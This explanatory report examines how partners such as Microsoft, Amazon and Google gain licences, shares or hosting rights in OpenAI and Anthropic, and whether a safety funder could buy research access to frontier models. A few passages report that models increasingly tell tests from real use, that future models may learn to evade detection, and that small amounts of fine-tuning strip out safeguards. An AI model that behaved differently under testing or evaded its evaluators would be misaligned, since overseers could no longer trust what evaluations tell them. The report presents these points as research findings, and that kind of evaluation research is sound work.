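# Investor and Strategic-Partner Rights to Frontier AI Models, and Whether a Safety Funder Could Obtain Them

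## What customers, shareholders and licensees can each obtain from an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Nearly everyone who uses these models is a customer who either types into an app or pays for a programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send text to the model and receive text back. This ordinary access does not let customers see the model's internals. A few large companies have arrangements that ordinary customers cannot buy. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. All three are strategic partners, meaning that they invest in a developer and also supply it, sell its models or build on them.

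AI safety researchers often want more access than a customer gets. They may want to examine a model's internal workings, test it before release, or learn how the developer trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited", and developers decide whether to grant it. A safety funder (a foundation, donor or fund that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI) might therefore wonder whether it could get its researchers such access the way partners do, through a large investment or a partnership contract.

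### Closed models and their weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run, study and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their frontier models closed and do not publish the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. The hidden procedure may include several models and extra steps before and after them, so a researcher who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, a description of the architecture and enough code for anyone with suitable hardware to run the model themselves.

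Money is one reason to keep weights secret. They are a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* (2024) calls obtaining it "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". A rival company with the file could avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A rival state could wipe out years of technological lead, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which also gives a non-commercial reason for secrecy. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Nobody can recall the file once it has spread, and removing the safeguards takes little work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

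Google DeepMind gives the same two reasons, misuse and intellectual property, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its first line of defence is to give individual employees access to the weights only while they need it. An outside funder who asks for the weights is asking for access that a careful developer withholds from most of its own staff.

### Levels of access

AI developers can offer several levels of access between a chat window and a copy of the weights, and different kinds of safety research need different levels. Researchers describe access with terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, white-box access means seeing everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers the range between.

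The programming interface gives black-box access that can be automated. A person at a chat window can try a few dozen questions, while a program can send thousands of variations of the same question and count the answers to measure how often a model misbehaves. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed twelve AI researchers and found that this access was enough for many evaluations of the time, though one doctoral student complained about the cost of running enough queries for statistical significance. Such testing can show that a failure exists but can hardly show that none does, since nobody can try every input. Good behaviour under test is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety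 Report 2026*.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When a developer offers it as a service, the customer uploads the examples, the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer queries the altered model without receiving the weights. This lets a researcher check whether a dangerous ability that the developer trained away comes back after a little retraining, which questioning the original model cannot settle. OpenAI sold the service to ordinary customers for years and is now withdrawing it. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. A research programme that relies on ordinary customer access can therefore lose it without any breach of contract.

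Developers also give selected outsiders models that the public cannot use, either unreleased versions or versions with fewer safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as black-box access. It is technically shallower than fine-tuning, but outsiders have found it harder to get. They can use these versions to test the worst a model could do before the public has it. Safeguards on the commercial product hide this, and a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability.

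METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering), all through an interface. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block any that depended on non-public information. Access can also be brief. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that, for the riskiest abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, OpenAI planned a standing programme to give vetted organisations versions with fewer safeguards.

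The next level of access lets a researcher read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it handles an input, and run experiments on them while the model stays on the developer's systems. This makes it possible to study how the model arrives at its output, which is called interpretability. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by tailoring its answers to their politics. Someone with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to activations, a researcher can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no usable record of the user's politics. That is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander to them than conversations alone could provide.

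Published research shows how much this level of access matters. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open-weight models, two used a mix of sources, and none relied on a programming interface alone. The sample leans towards industry because it began with papers from five AI companies and research groups, and it stops in April 2023, but zero out of 25 is hard to explain by sampling. METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that if future models show fewer visible faults, it may be because they have learned to evade detection. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

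Developers have reason to worry about this kind of access. Even the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word can reveal its size and architecture, and some combinations of internal readings could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues propose that researchers either submit experiments to run on the developer's servers, which they call "de facto white-box" access, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. In 2024 they still considered it an open research problem to design an interface flexible and secure enough for the remote option.

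The main advantage of having a copy of the weights is independence. Casper and colleagues find that de facto white-box access permits every technique that full white-box access does, apart from copying the model. But a researcher with a copy needs no approval for each experiment, and can repeat an old one after the developer has retired the model. OpenAI, for instance, plans to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on December 11, 2026. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. The holder of a copy also has to pay for machines that can run it and protect it from the same thieves as the developer does. For most projects, a good interface to the model's internals would probably serve a safety funder better, provided that the developer could not cut off access because it disliked the results.

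A full copy of the weights does not include the training data, source code, methods or internal test results behind them. Access to these is called "outside-the-box" access in the literature, and a person can have it without seeing the model's internals. It helps researchers study why a model behaves as it does. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed studies how training a model for one behaviour changes others. When a worrying behaviour appeared, this researcher could not tell whether the model had generalised in an unexpected way or had picked the behaviour up from its data. Another author had published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had gone through a common form of training on human feedback. Several credible sources later told the author that it had not, so the explanation no longer held.

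Some of this knowledge is written down, but some is known only to the developer's staff. Fine-tuning a large model well depends on code and settings that the developer's engineers may have spent weeks or months getting right, so Casper and colleagues count help from the developer's staff as a separate form of access.

Many safety researchers use open-weight models, where nearly all of this is possible without anyone's permission. Of the 18 academic papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, ten used open models only. But some behaviours appear only in the most capable systems, and one interviewee in 2023 described the best downloadable models as "maybe borderline viable" for such work. Although the gap between open and frontier models shifts with every release, a researcher who wants to know whether a particular frontier model is safe has to study that model.

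### Shares, governance, licences and hosting

None of these levels comes automatically with owning part of the company. Suppose a developer called Alder has trained a frontier model and deals with four outside organisations.

A pension fund owns a tenth of Alder in non-voting stock, which gives it a claim on the company's value but no vote except where the law requires one. The fund also has information rights, so Alder sends it accounts every quarter. If the fund's analysts want to use the model, they pay for API access like any other customer.

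Alder's founding documents let a charity that owns no shares appoint one of the company's seven directors. That director votes on budgets and the choice of chief executive, and can press management on safety. The right to appoint a director does not allow the charity's researchers to run experiments on the model.

A software company with no shares in Alder and no director on its board pays for an IP licence, a contract that lets it use Alder's models, code or methods on stated terms. This licence lets the company's engineers log in to Alder's systems, read the training code, inspect the model's internals and adapt the model for the company's products. They do not take a copy away. Whether they may publish what they learn about the model's faults depends on the licence's wording.

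Lastly, a data-centre operator hosts the model on its own machines and serves it to Alder's customers. The weights are in its building, but they are encrypted and the contract forbids the operator to inspect them. Its staff know less about the model than the software company's engineers do.

Only the software company could do interpretability research, although it owns no shares, appoints no director and does not host the model. A licence can grant any level of access that the two sides agree to, but one written for selling products might give no research rights.

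Real partnerships bundle these things together. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic deals. It lists equity, control rights, access to intellectual property, the placing of engineers in each other's companies and the offering of models on the partner's cloud as separate terms, and cautions that each term may not apply to every partnership. When a company announces all of them in one press release, a reader can easily assume that the investment bought access that a different clause granted. It would also be a mistake to assume that the investment had no bearing on access. Shares may carry no right to see a model, but a developer short of cash and computing power may have signed the licence only because the investment came with it.

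A safety funder needs to know which of the four (shares, governance, licence or hosting) gives Microsoft, Amazon and Google their access, and which of these it could acquire itself. Most of the contracts are unpublished or redacted, so the evidence on the partners comes from company statements, securities filings, the findings of competition authorities, and testimony and research that show the partners using their rights. The evidence on the funder's own prospects comes from the record of earlier safety-minded investors and of researchers who gained access without owning shares, and from the law on what a charity or fund may hold.

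## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models in the companies' own statements

Microsoft holds its shares in OpenAI and its licence to OpenAI's technology under separate contracts. In July 2019 the two companies signed a Limited Partnership Agreement for the investment and a Joint Development and Commercialisation Agreement for the technology. They rewrote both agreements in March 2021 and January 2023, both times as Microsoft invested more money.

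The best public record of these contracts is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The decision describes the main terms but leaves out many passages that the companies wanted to keep confidential. For the changes of October 2025 and April 2026, the public has the companies' own announcements, each about a page long. The 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

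The table gives the terms as the companies and the CMA describe them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Agreement | New money from Microsoft | What the licence covers | Exclusive? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Some technologies that precede AGI | Unclear | Unclear |
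| March 2021 | About $2 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), with exceptions that include AGI | Yes, but OpenAI keeps the same rights | 2030 |
| October 2025 | None announced | Models and products, including those after AGI; research methods on separate terms | Until AGI | 2032; for research methods, 2030 or AGI if earlier |
| April 2026 | None announced | Models and products | No | 2032 |

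### The licence from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and did not want to become a product company to get it. It announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising whatever came out of the partnership. The 2021 contract let OpenAI do some of this too, but the CMA's published text omits the details, as well as the sum Microsoft invested that year. The three rounds totalled $13 billion, including $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion.

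By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP, except for some that OpenAI reserved for itself, including IP relating to AGI. OpenAI kept identical rights to the licensed IP, and either company could use it to build and sell products, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly withheld. Each paid the other a share of the revenue. Exclusivity probably meant that OpenAI could not grant the same licence to anyone else, which would have shut out a safety funder along with Microsoft's competitors.

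The 2023 contract also required OpenAI to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA redacted the list. The list might show whether OpenAI had to hand over weights and code or merely permit Microsoft to use them. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so the weights were on Microsoft's machines in any case. As with the data-centre operator in the Alder example, hosting the weights would not by itself have allowed Microsoft's staff to inspect them.

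Microsoft's investment gave it much less than the licence did. OpenAI capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap went to its nonprofit parent. Microsoft could vote only on the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

A funder would have needed the licence rather than the shares to see a model. But the companies negotiated the licence and investment contracts together each time, and the CMA gives no separate price for the licence, so its price without the investment is unknown.

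### The exception for AGI

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could have kept using existing models and risked losing only later ones. The CMA's description fits TechRepublic's version better, because the CMA mentions OpenAI keeping exclusive rights to IP relating to AGI but not the rest of the licence ending. However, the clause may contain more than the CMA published.

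Another difficulty was that the 2019 contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, which has no test for deciding when a system outperforms humans at most valuable work. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. Willison quotes a December 2024 report, originally from the news outlet The Information, that the 2023 agreement set a financial test. Under this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

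Most of that sum would have gone to Microsoft. California Insider's coverage of the Musk trial describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that put the company's target return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025. If both reports are right, OpenAI would have passed the financial test at roughly the point where it could pay Microsoft in full. The exception would then have threatened Microsoft much less than the charter's wording suggests.

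*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that Microsoft nevertheless feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one high-performing model. A safety funder would have more reason to worry about such a clause than Microsoft did, because the funder's researchers would most want to study the most capable systems, which an AGI exception removes from the licence.

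### Models and research methods in the October 2025 agreement

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's agreement, and the talks took nearly a year. OpenAI (2025) published the new terms on October 28. Microsoft got a longer licence and about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst whom Nolan interviewed, thought Microsoft had traded its exclusivity as a cloud supplier, which it was already struggling to live up to, for long-term access to the technology. A safety funder would have no veto over a restructuring and no cloud business to bargain with.

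The October agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. The rights now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies did not explain that phrase. The licence excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Microsoft's rights stayed exclusive until AGI, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration. This protected Microsoft, since AGI would end its exclusivity and the revenue-sharing agreement, and OpenAI might want to end both. The announcement does not cover who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what standard they would apply.

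Separate terms covered research IP, which the companies defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". This included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to research IP would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The companies then said that research IP excludes a model's architecture (the design of its network), its weights, the inference code that runs it, the code for fine-tuning it, and IP in data-centre hardware and software. They added that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". The exclusion benefited Microsoft, because the earlier deadline for research IP did not apply to these rights. Microsoft's rights to weights and code presumably last as long as the main licence, through 2032, though the companies gave no separate date for them.

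The companies' text counts an internal model as research IP, to which Microsoft had rights until 2030 or AGI. The text also excludes weights from research IP, and Microsoft's rights to excluded items last longer. It does not specify whether an internal model's weights fall under the exclusion or the earlier deadline, but Microsoft has rights to them either way. Some press reports had this the wrong way round. Nolan wrote that Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights and core architectural details of production models until 2032, but would not have access to those of any models considered "research". The companies' text does not support the claim about research models.

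Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in 2029, uses it privately to speed up its own research, and releases it in 2032. In 2029 and 2030, Microsoft can claim the model as research IP, as long as the panel has not verified AGI. By 2031 that claim has lapsed, and Microsoft may have no right to the model unless the weights count separately. The main licence then covers the model from its release until the end of 2032. Access before release, which safety researchers often want, was therefore the first of Microsoft's rights due to end.

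Even so, the October terms covered more than any outside evaluator discussed earlier received. They included unreleased models, model weights, the code to run and adapt the models, and the methods used to develop them. The companies did not mention training data or internal test results.

### Compute thresholds

TechRepublic reports that the earlier contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own with OpenAI's research. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. But if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be "subject to compute thresholds".

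Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and more of it generally makes the model more capable. The companies gave no figures for the thresholds and did not explain what would happen to a model that reached one. Most likely, Microsoft could use what it learned from OpenAI to train its own models up to a threshold, and beyond that it would need OpenAI's consent or have to do without OpenAI's IP.

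OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", which left Microsoft plenty of room in October 2025. Developers keep building larger systems, so the limit could begin to constrain Microsoft within a few years. The condition does not apply to models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's IP, but these may be hard to identify once engineers who have read OpenAI's methods return to their own work.

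OpenAI was willing to share its methods with a potential rival as long as the contract restricted what the rival could build with them. Such a restriction would barely affect a safety funder, which has no plans to train a frontier model. A research licence could include a similar but much stricter restriction.

### The April 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed. The companies amended the contract two months later.

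OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of terms on April 27. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can serve all its products through any cloud company, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

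Willison took this last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way, and *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract*, a news report, adds that there is no longer an independent panel. For much of the October agreement, the announcement supports this reading. Microsoft's exclusivity, which AGI would have ended, is already gone. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI, and the main licence already covered post-AGI models under the October agreement.

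Microsoft's rights to research IP were to end early if the panel verified AGI, and the compute thresholds applied until OpenAI declared AGI. Neither company mentioned research IP, the panel or the thresholds in April. It is reasonable to infer that the panel has gone, since it would have little left to decide.

It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft still has a right to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models. It seems somewhat more likely that it does, because an amendment usually leaves in place whatever it does not change. The companies' use of "models and products" in April does not settle the question, because they used the same phrase for the main licence in October, when they covered research IP in a separate point. If the companies did abolish the panel, they must also have rewritten the end date for research IP, perhaps by keeping 2030 and dropping the reference to AGI.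 A funder who cites these rights as a current precedent should say that their survival is a guess.

The end of exclusivity is probably the more useful change for a funder. Before April 2026, OpenAI may have been unable to give an outside organisation a licence like Microsoft's. The published terms no longer prevent this, but OpenAI would still need a reason to grant such a licence.

### Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia

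Other companies have also invested heavily in OpenAI, and their publicly known rights mostly concern selling and hosting. Foley reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, nearly four times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

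At first, Amazon was not going to host the OpenAI products it sold. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in their February statement that Frontier would continue to run on Azure. So would any "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models resulting from the Amazon deal, meaning requests that the system answers without storing anything from earlier ones. This changed after the April amendment. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said AWS would offer OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for using models from various developers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Microsoft’s Exclusivity as Musk’s Lawsuit Goes to Trial*.

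Even if those models run on Amazon's machines, hosting alone would not let its staff inspect them. Amazon may also have other rights, such as rights to versions adapted for its own products. A right to distribute a model would give a safety researcher nothing beyond what a customer already has.

Less is public about SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. The CMA lists both as investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, and SoftBank as a funder of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. It does not record a licence for either company. This is weak evidence that they have none, because the CMA was investigating Microsoft's rights and had no need to describe anyone else's. But Microsoft's licence was exclusive at the time, so SoftBank and Nvidia are unlikely to have received a comparable one.

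Of these four investors, only Microsoft has a publicly known licence to the technology underlying OpenAI's products. It obtained the first version by investing $1 billion in 2019, when OpenAI had little to sell and few other ways to pay for computing power. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in 2026, but there is no public sign that it received the same rights, possibly because Microsoft's exclusivity was still in force when Amazon made its deal. A large investment in OpenAI did not reliably come with deep access to its models.

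### Details missing from the announcements

The announcements are good evidence of the licence's main terms. Both companies published the April list in the same words, and Microsoft, as a listed company, could face legal trouble for misdescribing an asset of this size to its shareholders. The announcements are much weaker evidence of what Microsoft's engineers can do with the models day to day.

A right to the weights might mean that OpenAI sends Microsoft the files for each new model, or only that Microsoft can run the files on Azure without opening them. A researcher could do interpretability work in the first case but perhaps not in the second. In February the companies wrote that Microsoft has a "license and access" to the IP, which suggests more than legal permission, but they did not describe how the access works.

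Permitted uses are also unclear. Microsoft wanted the technology for its products, and the announcements do not mention whether Microsoft may test a model for dangerous behaviour or experiment with removing its safeguards. The CMA's account of the 2023 contract redacts the end of a sentence about what neither company may do with OpenAI's models, and the end of the next sentence, about the use of OpenAI's IP.

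Confidentiality could matter even more to a safety funder. Research IP is defined as confidential methods, so Microsoft presumably cannot publish them. A researcher working under the same terms might find a serious fault in a model and be unable to tell anyone outside the two companies. The funder would have paid for knowledge it could not use to warn the public or help other researchers.

A share offering could fill some of these gaps. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its important contracts and often file copies, usually with sensitive parts removed. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had filed confidentially, which lets the regulator review the papers before the public sees them. In September OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety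 risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1 it was aiming for the first half of 2027. OpenAI does not appear to have released a prospectus yet. If it does, the filing may include the current agreement with Microsoft and so resolve the question about research IP.

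## What Anthropic's filings and announcements show about Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic has made the kind of disclosure that OpenAI has put off. It filed for a public share offering on October 26, 2026, amended the filing in November, and listed on Nasdaq on November 19. The prospectus and its attached contracts describe who owns and controls the company and what its biggest backers agreed to pay. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent, but neither has an ordinary vote. There is no public sign that either holds a licence to study the weights of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, or to use the methods behind it.

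### Money invested and cloud spending owed

The stakes in the table come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The cloud spending comes from the November 2 amendment, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The table includes Nvidia because it invested alongside the cloud companies.

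| Partner | Invested | Further money on offer | Stake at the listing | Minimum cloud spending owed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | 14.6%, non-voting | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $33 billion | Up to $10 billion | 13.4%, non-voting | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Less than about $5 billion at the listing; earlier sum unclear | Unclear | Unclear | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
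| Nvidia | $10 billion at the listing; earlier sum unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and bought $10 billion of its non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. The notes were by far the better bargain. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), while the public paid $83.

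A billion dollars buys about 478 million shares at $2.09 each, but only 12 million, less than 0.1% of the company, at the offer price of $83. The 478 million shares would be worth nearly $40 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock on November 20. A safety funder that invested now would pay roughly what Broadcom paid, and the terms Amazon got as an early lender are no longer available.

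Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and has converted only some of its notes. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but the contract allows conversion only while the stake is at or below 12 percent. It is unclear how Amazon can hold 14.6 percent under this cap. The cap may apply to Amazon's share of a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon could have waived the cap for the listing and chose not to. The cap therefore probably suits Amazon, perhaps because a larger stake would attract scrutiny from competition authorities, and Anthropic cannot count on it to limit Amazon's stake.

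Google had invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing. A March 2026 agreement allowed it to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price, and it did. If the purchase had taken Google past an ownership threshold in the contract, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the remaining money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The purchase also reduced the amount Anthropic could still request from Google under a linked financing agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion.

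Amazon and Google both attached conditions to their later funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, presumably including the $10 billion still to come. Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out both the revenue targets and the capacity figures. Amazon's offer of its remaining $15 billion expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to the Amazon filing that *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes. If the listing counts as one, the offer ends around May 2029.

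The known conditions concern sales and chips, but a safety funder could also pay in instalments, each due only after Anthropic had delivered an agreed piece of research access.

Microsoft and Nvidia followed in November 2025, when they announced investments of up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively. It is unclear how much of this they had paid before the listing. At the listing, both bought non-voting shares in a $26 billion private sale to seven suppliers. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each and Broadcom about $1 billion. That left roughly $5 billion for Microsoft, AMD, Micron and TSMC together, so Microsoft's purchase was small by the standards of the other cloud companies.

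Far more money is due to go back to the partners. Anthropic has promised the three cloud companies at least $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is slightly looser because Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. On top of the minimum, Anthropic expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031.

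Amazon therefore has at least six dollars of cloud orders for every dollar it has invested, and Google has more than three and a half. These orders give both companies a strong reason to finance Anthropic even without any right to its technology, although orders are not profit. Anthropic also has a reason to refuse them such a right, because Amazon and Google sell their own models, Nova and Gemini. Anthropic describes its three cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." A safety funder that built no models would not pose the same commercial threat.

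### Share classes and votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Three exist only to allocate votes and carry no claim on the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
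| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

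A partner cannot gain votes by converting its Class N shares. They become voting Class A shares only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

If Anthropic's management refused to let Amazon's researchers study Claude's internals, Amazon could not vote to replace the directors. If Amazon sold its whole stake to a sympathetic outside fund, the fund would hold 1.94 billion voting shares, but the founders would still outvote it because their one share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. The founders' share elects only a minority of the board, and the trust elects the rest.

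*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the limits on the founders' control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide. The founders lose that share once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Neither event would give Amazon or Google a vote on their Class N shares. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also gives a class of shareholders a legal right to vote on some changes to its own rights, but this right is narrow. It protects an investment and does not concern research.

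Like the charity in the Alder example, the trust can press for safety through the board but has no known power to send in researchers to run experiments. A safety funder with a large stake probably could not install its own staff as trustees either, because Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

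Anthropic has already put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, to charitable use by placing them in its Public Benefit Fund. Separate contracts give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote two charities' shares.

An outside funder would more likely buy Class A shares on the exchange. Anthropic warns holders of these shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Buying a tenth of the company at the offer price would have cost more than $100 billion and left the funder in much the same position as the pension fund that owned a tenth of Alder.

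Amazon, Google and Microsoft's influence over Anthropic comes from their commercial contracts with it. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. They also supply much of its computing power. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". If Amazon asked for a favour, Anthropic would have to consider its supply of chips and its access to customers as well as Amazon's shareholding. A funder with the same number of shares but no such contracts could not apply that pressure.

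### Licences and information rights

An investor that does not control Anthropic could still have bought a licence to its technology, and the exhibits filed in October are the obvious place to look for one. According to Rijo, they include an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, a credit agreement, office leases, pay and share plans, and the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' company. Rijo's list does not include a licence to Claude's weights, training methods or unreleased models.

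The absence of a licence from the list is weak evidence that none exists, because companies do not have to file every commercial agreement. The cloud contracts behind the $276 billion of minimum spending exist but are not on the list either. A licence could be part of a cloud or distribution contract that Anthropic did not file, or a clause in one of the financing agreements.

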